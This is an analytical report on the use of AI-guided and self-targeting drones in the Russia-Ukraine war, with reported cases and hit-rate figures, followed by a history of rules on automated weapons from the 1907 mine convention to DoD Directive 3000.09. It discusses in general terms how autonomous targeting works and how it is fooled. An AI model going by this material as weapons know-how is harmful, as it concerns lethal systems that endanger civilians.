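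During the drone's final approach, the target vehicle may drive into a village or stop beside a bus. The people who get out may be civilians, or soldiers with their hands up. If jamming has cut the live video, the pilot can't see any of this and so can't steer away, switch to another target or abort in response.

The pilot is still in the loop, because a person authorised this particular attack. As DroneXL puts it, "A human still finds the target and commits the strike." But after the link fails, the pilot no longer knows what is happening around the target and cannot stop the attack. Meaningful human control requires five things, including that knowledge and the ability to stop the attack. The outcome then depends on how well the pilot judged the target when marking it and how much has changed since.

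Older weapons have the same limitation. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and the gun crew usually cannot see where it lands. But a shell is aimed at a fixed place, and people can check beforehand who is there. A drone locked onto an object follows it wherever it moves, or flies somewhere else if the software tracks it incorrectly.

It is fairer to compare a guided drone with an FPV drone that has lost its link and has no guidance. Nobody controls the unguided drone either, and it may come down on anyone. The guided drone is probably more likely to hit what the pilot chose, which is safer for people nearby. But guidance makes attacks possible that would otherwise not happen. Mex said of a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank that without guidance "we simply could not hit it". Jajcay's team used to turn down missions because of jamming. As more crews accept such missions, more attacks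 will end without an operator watching.

### How much guidance improves the hit rate

Most of the published hit rates come from people who fly, buy or sell these drones. Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, reports the most recent and most cautious-looking claim, which is that the two companies expect their guided drone to be two to four times as effective.

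| Who supplied the figure | Date | Hits without guidance | Hits with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official quoted by Reuters | July 2024 | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (forecast) |
| Jajcay, from his team's sorties | 2024–25 | 43% | No figure |
| Soldiers and companies interviewed by CSIS | By early 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Test data reported by Le Monde, via RBC-Ukraine | 2025 | No figure | First 10 launches out of 10 |
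| Two manufacturers, in Smith | April 2026 | No figure | 2–4 times as effective |

Hit rates without guidance differ partly because people count missions differently. Jajcay left out missions that his team declined, and including them lowers his rate to between 20 and 30 per cent. Another weapon had also already hit most of his team's targets. Rates also vary with skill, and interviewees told CSIS that the best pilots hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time unaided. A rise to 75 per cent would roughly double the rate for those pilots, while for a beginner it could mean seven times as many hits.

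Jajcay's count offers a rough check on the higher figures. Jamming and interference together brought down the drone in about 37 per cent of his team's sorties. If guidance had saved all of those drones and they had all succeeded, the hit rate would have risen from 43 to 80 per cent. That is an upper limit, because some drones lose the link before the pilot finds a target and some warheads fail to explode. A good team could possibly reach 70 to 80 per cent, but only if almost nothing else went wrong.

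Nobody has published a comparison in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without terminal guidance, but guidance almost certainly improves their hit rate. CSIS reports that crews using it need one or two drones to destroy a target instead of eight or nine, so they will want it even if the exact improvement is uncertain.

### Scarce and hunted pilots

Pilots are harder to replace than drones. Ukraine's basic course for drone pilots took about five weeks when Jajcay served, and a pilot needed months to become highly proficient. LSE IDEAS cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability account for up to 80 per cent of a mission's success.

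Both armies therefore try to kill the other side's pilots. Russia's elite Rubikon unit tracks and hunts them, according to Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025). Ukraine rewards its units with points that they can exchange for equipment, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* reports that killing a drone operator now earns twice as many points as killing an infantry soldier. Pilots are also in danger on the way to their positions. One in Volkov's unit told CEPA that vehicles drop supplies short of the position because drones would spot them, and crews walk the last five to seven kilometres.

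UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reported in April 2026 that Russia was also having trouble recruiting enough people for its drone forces, which it planned to expand to 165,500 by the end of the year.

Terminal guidance eases the shortage of skilled pilots. Each pilot needs fewer attempts per target and so can destroy more targets, and beginners can do work that used to require an expert. CSIS found that soldiers could learn the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

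The short training weakens operators' control. A soldier can learn in half an hour which switch to flip, but probably not when the software is likely to mistake a puddle for a truck. Patriot crews had a similar gap in their training. Unlike those crews, a drone pilot sees the target before marking it, and a single error does less damage.

### Interceptor drones

Long-range drones create a different shortage for defenders because so many arrive together. ISW (2026) counted 181 Russian drones launched at Ukraine in a single night in early August. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* points out that one operator can engage only a limited number of targets a minute.

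Ukraine increasingly meets these attacks with interceptors, small drones that chase and destroy other drones. The air force officer in charge of them said in February 2026 that they accounted for 30 per cent of the Russian drones and other aerial targets Ukraine destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). The Ukrainian commander-in-chief said they destroyed more than 3,500 in May (UNN, *Next-generation interceptors*).

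Suppose the attacking drones are within reach for 30 minutes. If a pilot needs ten minutes to fly an interceptor to one target, stopping 181 drones takes about 60 pilots in the right places, even if nobody misses. If software does the flying and a person spends one minute on each target, about six operators are enough.

In June 2026 Ukraine's government announced a system that divides the work between the operator and the software. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors*, the operator watches targets in real time, selects one and orders the attack. The system then guides the interceptor to the target, identifies it, follows it and destroys it. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, Fedorov summed up the operator's part as "one click". The ministry says the technology automates 95 per cent of the interception and has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv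 region.

That percentage is not a success rate. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* separately reports success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptors, but gives no source or method. It also mentions that ministry rules require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception.

The order of the steps matters more than the percentage. An FPV pilot sees the target through the camera before marking it. An operator of the new interceptor picks a track on a display, and the software compares the track with the camera image only as the interceptor closes in. The operator therefore decides from the track, as a Patriot operator did in semi-automatic mode. A mistake is less likely to kill anyone, because the intended targets carry no crew. The main danger is to other aircraft in the same airspace, including Ukraine's own drones.

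Russian manufacturers have begun attaching jammers to attack drones, according to Euromaidan Press, so an interceptor may lose its link to its operator just as it gets close. Russia's jet-powered models also make the operator's job harder, because they now fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, about three times as fast as propeller-driven ones. In September, Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine was stopping just over half of the jet drones.

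In March 2026 the Snake Island Institute described two Ukrainian systems, both already used in combat, that let pilots fly interceptors from protected places far from the launch site. Commanders can reassign pilots to other sectors without relocating them, although technicians still have to prepare the drones near the front. This eases the pilot shortage while keeping a person at the controls, as long as the longer control link keeps working.

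### Keeping the operator connected

An army can keep control of the final approach under jamming by using fibre-optic drones. Each drone unwinds a thin glass thread behind it that carries the video and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and hills don't block the connection. The Atlantic Council describes a range of over 30 kilometres with a "crystal-clear video feed". The pilot can watch the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment.

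A link to the drone lets the pilot call off a strike, but this protects civilians only if the pilot is willing to hold back. ISW notes that live video should help FPV pilots spare civilians, yet Russian pilots have attacked clearly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

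Fibre also has practical drawbacks. The thread can snag or break, and it may tangle if the drone circles or doubles back. A spool can weigh more than a kilogram, leaving less capacity for explosives. In mid-2025 Jajcay reported that ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone, and that several pilots he knew resisted using it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gives the usual range in January 2026 as 15 to 25 kilometres, and quotes soldiers who complained of shortages and faulty spools.

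At that time, fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front, according to a Ukrainian officer. Supply has grown quickly since. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that the defence ministry received 374,000 of them in 2025, and that deliveries in 2026 had passed 92 per cent of that total by April. At that pace Ukraine would receive about a million over the year, or one for every seven drones it planned to build. Russia seems to rely on them more. One Ukrainian drone operator told Gwara Media (2026) in May that, by his estimate, 90 per cent of Russian attack drones in his part of the Kharkiv region used fibre, some with 50 kilometres of cable.

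Satellite internet is another way to keep a pilot connected. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) reports from a regiment whose heavy attack drones take their commands by satellite from a control room that can be anywhere in Ukraine. An analyst told 404 Media in May 2026 that Russia cannot practically jam Starlink, the American satellite service, and that a Starlink antenna now costs less than the longest spools of fibre. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has put cameras on its long-range drones and connected them through mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for others. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that some also have navigation that compares the ground below with stored map images. The mesh network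 lets an operator take part in the final approach of a weapon that used to fly to fixed coordinates, while the stored images let it navigate with less outside help.

Which of these methods spreads fastest may depend on price. Ukraine makes no optical fibre, and drones destroyed Russia's only factory in the spring of 2025, so both countries depend on China. DroneXL reports that companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Google are also bidding up the price of fibre as they buy it for their data centres. Yaroslav Azhniuk, the head of The Fourth Law, said in EMPR.media's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* that the fibre shortage was pushing manufacturers and units towards autonomous guidance, which is cheaper and works over longer distances. He sells such guidance, so he has an interest in saying so, but the costs support his claim. A unit that cannot get fibre can buy a guidance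 module for $100 or less, but its pilot then loses the view of the last few hundred metres whenever the enemy jams the link.

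## Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine

With terminal guidance, a pilot marks a particular van and a computer follows it. With a self-targeting drone, people choose an area and a class of targets, such as military trucks, before launch, and the software picks which truck to attack. The drone needs no link to an operator, so jamming that link doesn't stop it. Ukraine and Russia have both tested drones like this. Most of the evidence comes from people who build or promote the drones, or from Ukrainian investigators who took Russian ones apart.

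### From one target to a class of targets

Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews in the spring of 2026, describes how such a flight would work:

1. The drone finds its way by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain.
2. When its camera picks up an object, a neural network scores how closely the object resembles the targets it has trained on.
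3. If the score passes a set threshold, the drone locks on and dives.

According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, Ukrainian drones can recognise dozens of types of military object, and operators set the parameters before launch.

People therefore make all their decisions before the drone leaves: whether to launch it, where and for how long it may search, and what it may attack. They also have to set the threshold. The drone will pass over real targets that are half hidden if the threshold is high, and attack things that only look like targets if it is low.

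The limit on area can fail when jamming knocks out satellite navigation. The drone then has to work out from its camera whether it has reached the search area, and snow can confuse software that was not trained on it. If the drone gets lost, it may search the wrong village.

The limit on time matters because what people know about an area goes out of date. If a drone flies 25 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour and then searches for ten minutes before striking, the last human judgement about the target area may be 25 minutes old. In the earlier example of terminal guidance, where the pilot marked a parked van and then lost the link, the pilot's information was 33 seconds old.

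The risk of mistakes probably depends most on the type of target a weapon is set to find. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy NG can already search for enemy radars by themselves, but few other objects emit signals like those of a military radar. A drone that relies on a camera, however, has to distinguish an army truck from a farmer's truck. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels in size.

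A commander may have hours to choose these limits, like a captain setting up an automatic gun. But after launch, nobody can question the software's choice of target, see who is standing next to it or call off the attack.

The reported cases differ in how much people decided beforehand and in who vouches for the story.

| Case | What people set | What the software reportedly chose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
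| Near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | An area | Anything it found there | Weak: one account, from the developer |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A petrol station | What to hit at the station | Strong that nobody was steering, moderate that the software chose |
| Russia's V2U, from 2025 | Not known | Targets, and how to coordinate several drones | Moderate for what it can do, weak for what it has done |
| Ukrainian swarm software, by 2025 | A target or target zone | When to attack, and which drone goes first | Fairly good: the company and Ukrainian officers |
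| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Not known | Targets | Fairly good that tests took place, almost nothing on results |

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The claim that Ukrainian drones have killed soldiers without human direction rests on the account of one Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He gave it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported it on 10 June.

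Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that in 2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in the east, in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator Mode". The drones had no communications link and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the only limit he described was the area.

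A later flight can find bodies and a wrecked truck, but it cannot easily show what hit them, because other weapons were in use all along that front. It also cannot show whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. UNITED24 Media describes Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence that a fully autonomous system has killed soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably never will, because it officially has no such weapons in service.

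The story is still plausible. Terminal guidance and object recognition were both reaching the front in 2024, and a developer could combine them. Kokhanovskyy had some reason to keep quiet, since Ukraine's rules forbid what he described. But he also supplies drone technology, and other officials at the event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, so publicity could have helped his business.

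If each hit took one drone, three of the ten reportedly struck a target, compared with 43 per cent of sorties for Jajcay's team, which used piloted drones. One test with ten drones is too small to establish a hit rate, but the result does not support the claim that everything in the area would die. AVBrief reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop.

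An earlier attack of this kind may have taken place in Libya. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, approached a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider. The drone had no human pilot, according to Kramer's New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026).

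Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of that report, lists the findings from this and other Molniya drones that struck the city:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said it held images of the terrain, for navigation, and code that revealed which objects the software had trained to recognise, such as propane tanks.

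Investigators concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would choose a target, most likely the propane tanks.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone by radio. A person can also fly a drone through a fibre-optic cable, without radio, but the drone then has to carry a large spool of cable, and the findings include no mention of one.

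The computer is weaker evidence than the code. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, and such a computer could be used only for navigation or terminal guidance. As for the code, nobody can mark a target for a drone in flight if it has no link to an operator, so software on it that recognises propane tanks has little purpose except to find one to attack.

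Only Ukrainian officials have described the code. The New York Times saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia identified from the pictures. Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the remains of the drone that killed the three people. It is unclear which drone the readable computer came from. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) implies that it was the fatal one, while The Insider refers to computers from other Russian drones. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

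It is therefore very likely that nobody was steering the drone, and likely that its software was meant to choose the final target. Nobody has shown that the software had chosen a target before the drone hit the wall.

Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The three people died because the drone crashed on the way to its target, not because its software mistook them for something else. An older model flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall. People had already made the most important decision by sending the drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. Ukraine says these tests began in May.

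A pilot with live video might have avoided the wall or turned away on seeing people. But if ordered to destroy the station, the pilot might have gone on to hit the tanks, which could have killed more people.

### The V2U and other Russian drones

Russia's V2U is a more ambitious design. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes it as a strike drone that identifies and selects targets independently, and says Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025. Citing an April 2026 CSIS report, Frontliner adds that the V2U can operate alone in adverse conditions and coordinate with dozens of others.

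Investigators can learn a great deal about a drone's hardware and software from an intercepted one, but not how often V2Us have picked their own targets in combat or how often they picked correctly. Frontliner does not describe a particular strike. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at ISW, was more cautious, telling Euromaidan Press that spring that Russian operators still had to determine the target, which the drone could then pursue, and that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". Both descriptions could be accurate if Russia has drones that can select targets but rarely lets them do it.

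Ukrainian officers and specialists have made similar claims about other Russian models. Frontliner says the Geran-4, which appeared in 2026, detects and strikes targets on its own. In a LinkedIn post reported in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the Ukrainian general Klochkov claimed that the MS001, a version of the long-range Shahed, does the same. His post also criticised slow weapons development in Ukraine, so he had a reason to emphasise the threat. Shevchuk's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who examined an intercepted drone, as calling the technology "our future threat".

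### Ukrainian swarms and the tests in Crimea

Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets several drones coordinate an attack among themselves. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, describes a night mission in which three drones flew to a Russian position and decided when to strike. Usually a reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the drones carrying bombs decide which drops first. They can adjust if, for example, one runs low on power.

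Ukrainian officers said they had used the software in more than 100 missions by September 2025, against trenches, equipment and infrastructure. No other case in the table has evidence of regular use. A mission typically involved three drones and never more than eight. It needed three operators instead of nine. In early versions, the drones exchanged so much data that they overloaded their own network.

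Swarmer's chief executive said that an operator sets the target and "the drones do the rest". The company also stresses that humans authorise the strikes. Both can be true, because a person can authorise an attack without choosing when it happens. Drones sent to a position that a person has named are not really choosing their own targets, but they come much closer to doing so if the operator gives them only a zone.

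Giving up control of the timing matters more at a road or bridge, where a bus could arrive within minutes, than at a trench, where the people are almost certainly soldiers. Supervision also gets harder as groups of drones grow. One person might keep track of three drones, but Swarmer has tested 25 together and was preparing trials with more than 100.

Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026, after President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister, that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system. Meduza reports that the tests took place in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, and that nobody has reported any deaths from them. Gizmodo says only that there were no civilian casualties. Neither outlet explains what the drones attacked or what limits people had set.

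Fedorov's account is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's that Ukraine has run such tests. As minister, he could have known about the tests directly, and they are awkward for a government whose rules prohibit fully autonomous operation. He is not a neutral source, though. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that in September he launched a defence technology venture that aims to replace people on the battlefield.

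### How common self-targeting was by late 2026

In October 2026, Ukrainian troops were describing strikes in which the operator seemed to have little left to do. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. No operator any more"), Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report on how the armed forces use AI, quotes one person who was delighted that the AI can spot a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not even see, and is already homing in on it with a little square.

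The square resembles the marker that pilots of guided drones see on their screens. If it is that marker, a pilot was still watching and may have had to confirm the target, so the quotation is not clear evidence of a drone attacking by itself. But it suggests that some pilots now accept targets they could not have found themselves. These pilots are formally in the loop but rely on the software to identify the target.

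The official figures don't show how many drones choose their own targets, because they cover too many kinds of drone. InternetUA reports Ukraine's claim that strikes using AI increased tenfold in 2026, but terminal guidance may well account for most of those strikes. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026), citing the defence ministry, reports that the Ukrainian military's online marketplace had 46 AI products in August. They include modules for recognising targets, stabilising the picture and guiding the drone to impact, all of which a pilot can use while still choosing each target. The ministry aims to put machine vision or AI on every drone at the front.

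A National Guard drone developer with the call sign Walrus told Euromaidan Press that both sides were already capable of full autonomy but that "currently it's not widely employed". He expected its use to grow over the next 18 months. In September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. McAuliffe wrote the same month in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years.

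The available evidence fits these assessments. By late 2026, both armies regularly used terminal guidance, and Ukrainian units had used swarm software in many missions. Drones that picked their own targets were still mostly in testing, though Russia tested them in attacks on a populated city.

Cost may be one reason. A Jetson Orin computer costs a few hundred dollars, which could raise the cost of a $500 sortie by half or more, while a terminal guidance module costs $100 or less. The cheaper module does most of what an army needs as long as a pilot is available and can fly the drone close enough to mark a target. The Jetson would be easier to justify if pilots were scarce or if jammers cut the link long before the target came into view.

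Ukraine may also have considered using such drones on a much larger scale. *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) relays a report in The Atlantic about a plan to disrupt air traffic around Moscow. Two anonymous sources said the drones could identify targets despite jamming. Preparations reportedly stopped in July 2026, and a Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project had existed.

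Armies could be using self-targeting drones more often than these accounts suggest. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Ukrainian investigators learned about the drones in Zaporizhzhia partly because some failed to explode. If a Ukrainian drone selected a truck on its own behind Russian lines, outsiders would have trouble telling that strike from one where an operator chose the target.

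### Mistakes, and the comparison with a shell

In battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, an officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press. The software had been trained on a lot of footage of Russian tanks but still overlooked "quite a lot of stuff", the officer said. Several people Euromaidan Press interviewed were worried about false alarms, which can kill civilians or friendly soldiers, whereas a missed tank wastes a drone.

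Developers publish much less about false alarms. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said its software identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That figure does not show how often the software mistakes something else for a Russian target. That rate also depends on where people use the software.

Suppose a program recognises 80 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. Near the front, it searches an area with five military and five civilian trucks. On average, it will target four military trucks and 0.25 civilian ones, so about 6 per cent of its targets will be civilian. In a town with five military and 95 civilian trucks, it will target four military trucks and nearly five civilian ones, so more than half its targets will be civilian. The program's error rates are the same in both places, so the person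 who sets the search area determines most of the risk.

After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russia repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them to confuse target-recognition software, according to Stepanenko. Such disguises mainly cause the software to miss targets, but an army that responds by lowering the threshold for identifying a target will also get more false alarms.

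Kramer reports that some experts take the opposite view of the risk and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI. An artillery shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit, while a drone with a camera can at least check for a target before it attacks. The argument is convincing where the alternative is a barrage. An army trying to destroy two trucks in a wood would probably endanger fewer people with two drones that look for trucks than with dozens of shells.

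A camera protects bystanders only if the software can recognise them and break off the attack. A program trained only to find propane tanks will not detect the customers beside them. The software would also have to tell soldiers from civilians, and soldiers who are fighting from those who are surrendering. The drones near Chasiv Yar apparently had no such safeguards, since Kokhanovskyy said they would kill everything they saw.

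For most strikes in this war, self-targeting drones should be compared with piloted drones rather than artillery. Piloted drones already do most of what shells used to do, so a self-targeting drone will often replace a weapon whose operator can see the target and call off the attack. Self-targeting drones are easier to justify where jamming would blind the pilot anyway, or where no pilot is available.

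Software that made fewer mistakes than pilots could still lead to more civilian deaths if it allowed many more attacks. If it attacked the wrong object half as often per launch, but an army launched four times as many drones because each no longer needed its own pilot, the number of mistaken attacks would double.

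## How written rules on automated weapons fare in wartime

Ukraine has reportedly tested self-targeting drones even though its defence ministry's rules prohibit them. For more than a century, governments have been writing rules for weapons that fire by themselves, starting with naval mines.

### The one-hour mine

A contact mine explodes when a ship's hull touches it, whoever owns the ship. Mines badly damaged merchant shipping both during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and after the fighting stopped, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014). The strongest naval powers then wanted a ban, especially on drifting mines. Rising naval powers refused because mines helped them blockade ports and slow pursuers.

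Hague Convention VIII of 1907 was the compromise. In the English text that the U.S. State Department publishes, the main rules are:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- Nobody may mine an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping.
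- States at war must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping, and announce unwatched minefields as soon as "military exigencies" permit.

The one-hour rule limited where a mine could do harm. In a one-knot current, a mine that goes dead after an hour threatens ships within about one nautical mile of where it entered the water. If it stays live for 30 days, it could drift 720 nautical miles. The rule also suited navies, because an hour was long enough for a fleeing warship to drop mines behind it and escape. Although Germany objected to the rule, it offered to give up unanchored mines altogether for five years, according to a 1914 newspaper held by the National Library of New Zealand, but too few states accepted.

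The convention gave nobody the power to waive these rules, but it had other gaps. States that did not yet own suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The ban on mining against commerce was easy to evade because a navy could always claim another purpose, as the legal scholars Schindler and Toman point out in an introduction reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*. France and Germany had also rejected that article. Above all, the convention applied only if every state in the war had joined it. Russia is not among the signatories listed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907), so strictly speaking the convention bound nobody in the First World War.

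The naval historian Goldrick writes in *Anti-access for Sea Control* that the German ship *Königin Luise* laid mines outside territorial waters in the North Sea on the day Britain entered the war. The British sank the ship, but its mines sank the cruiser *Amphion* the next day.

On 23 August 1914 the British Admiralty complained that German mines "do not become harmless after a certain number of hours", in a statement reprinted in *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915). This would have broken the one-hour rule only if the mines were unanchored, and the Admiralty did not say that they were. In September the government told the House of Lords that Germany's conduct was inconsistent with "the spirit of the Hague Convention", according to Hansard (1914). Italy, then neutral, protested to Austria that month after floating mines reportedly destroyed several Italian fishing boats. Such complaints are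 weak evidence that the one-hour rule was broken, because a floating mine may be an anchored one that has broken loose.

Goldrick writes that two rules for anchored mines, the ban on mining against commerce and the rule about broken moorings, proved unrealistic. Britain's moorings were so poor that mines in the English Channel dragged several miles within days, as the people responsible for their design had expected.

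Two British practices probably did more for safety, and both served British interests. The navy announced a mined area off the German coast and reduced it slightly in 1917 after Dutch and Danish protests, because its blockade of Germany was already angering neutral countries. It also fitted some mines with plugs that were supposed to dissolve after 38 days and sink the mines, so that British ships could use the water again. The plugs were unreliable, and the British feared that one of their own minelayers had hit an old mine that was still live.

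The states had agreed to reopen the question six months before the convention's first seven years ended. That date fell in July 1916, during the war. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, judged that both world wars amply showed how inadequate the 1907 rules were.

The idea behind the one-hour rule has held up better than the rule itself. According to *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014), one principle still in force is that states at war must keep some control over their mines or be able to make them safe if they lose that control. Chatham House says the convention has become customary law, so it binds even states that never signed it.

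### "Positive human control"

The American rule for air defence was much vaguer. Hawley wrote in 2017 that systems such as Patriot had operated for roughly 20 years under a legal mandate for "positive human control". If so, the mandate was already in force when Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

Officials never had to waive this requirement, because nobody had clearly defined it and they considered it met as long as someone was at the console. A mine that explodes after two hours has broken the one-hour rule whatever its owner intended, but there was no similar test for whether a Patriot battery met its requirement. Hawley found that the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used its air defences.

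The phrase could have been defined in a way that inspectors could check. Hawley connects it with what he calls prudent use, which requires crews who accept that the system can be wrong and who have trained on "tough cases". An inspector could count how many such cases a crew had worked through. But Hawley also thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, inspections under a strict definition would have found that many crews fell short, and commanders would have had to choose between following the rule and using the automatic mode.

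### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons is more precise, but it mostly governs what happens before a weapon reaches its crew. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement and that there are plans for realistic testing. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as an official stressed to Breaking Defense (2023) when the current version came out.

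A weapon can avoid the senior review in three ways.

Supervised defences against sudden or massed attack are exempt from the review if they target objects and not people. This is reasonable for a gun like Phalanx, which has only seconds to act, but the exemption would probably also cover a Patriot battery guarding a base against ballistic missiles. If the battery's computer labelled an aircraft as a missile, the rule against targeting people would not protect the pilot.

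The US deputy secretary of defense can waive the Pentagon's review of an automated weapon in cases of "urgent military need", but not the separate legal review. This at least makes one senior official responsible. The Pentagon publishes no list of reviews or waivers, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has conducted or waived reviews.

Weapons classed as semi-autonomous do not need the review, but Just Security reports that some of them are able to operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Nothing in the machine prevents such a weapon from choosing its own targets, so a commander who is losing pilots or radio links could order it to be used that way.

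The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to be designed so that they could not select new targets after losing contact with their operator. A drone built this way could finish its approach to a van that its operator had already marked, but it could not search for another. Jamming would not weaken this safeguard, because the restriction takes effect when the link fails.

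Officials' descriptions of the policy have loosened. DiNapoli quotes an Army colonel who said in 2021, about defences against small drones, "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop." Three years later, the Pentagon's chief AI officer doubted that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. The directive never required a person to approve each attack, so it did not prevent this change. The colonel was describing rules of engagement, which commanders can change much faster than the directive.

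### The 2026 revision

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

An annual review could strengthen or weaken the rules. The memorandum also refers to eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Gallego warned the defence secretary that rushed changes could lead to more friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to turn a host country against American bases. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that risk, and whether the group developing its autonomous weapons had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

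CSIS supports the revision for a different reason. It argues that the directive's definition should also cover software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them, because the decision to attack increasingly happens in that software. That would bring more systems under review, but CSIS also urges the United States to start experimenting now, because Russia is already learning from combat and "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". A wider definition with quicker reviews might give each system less scrutiny than the old rules did.

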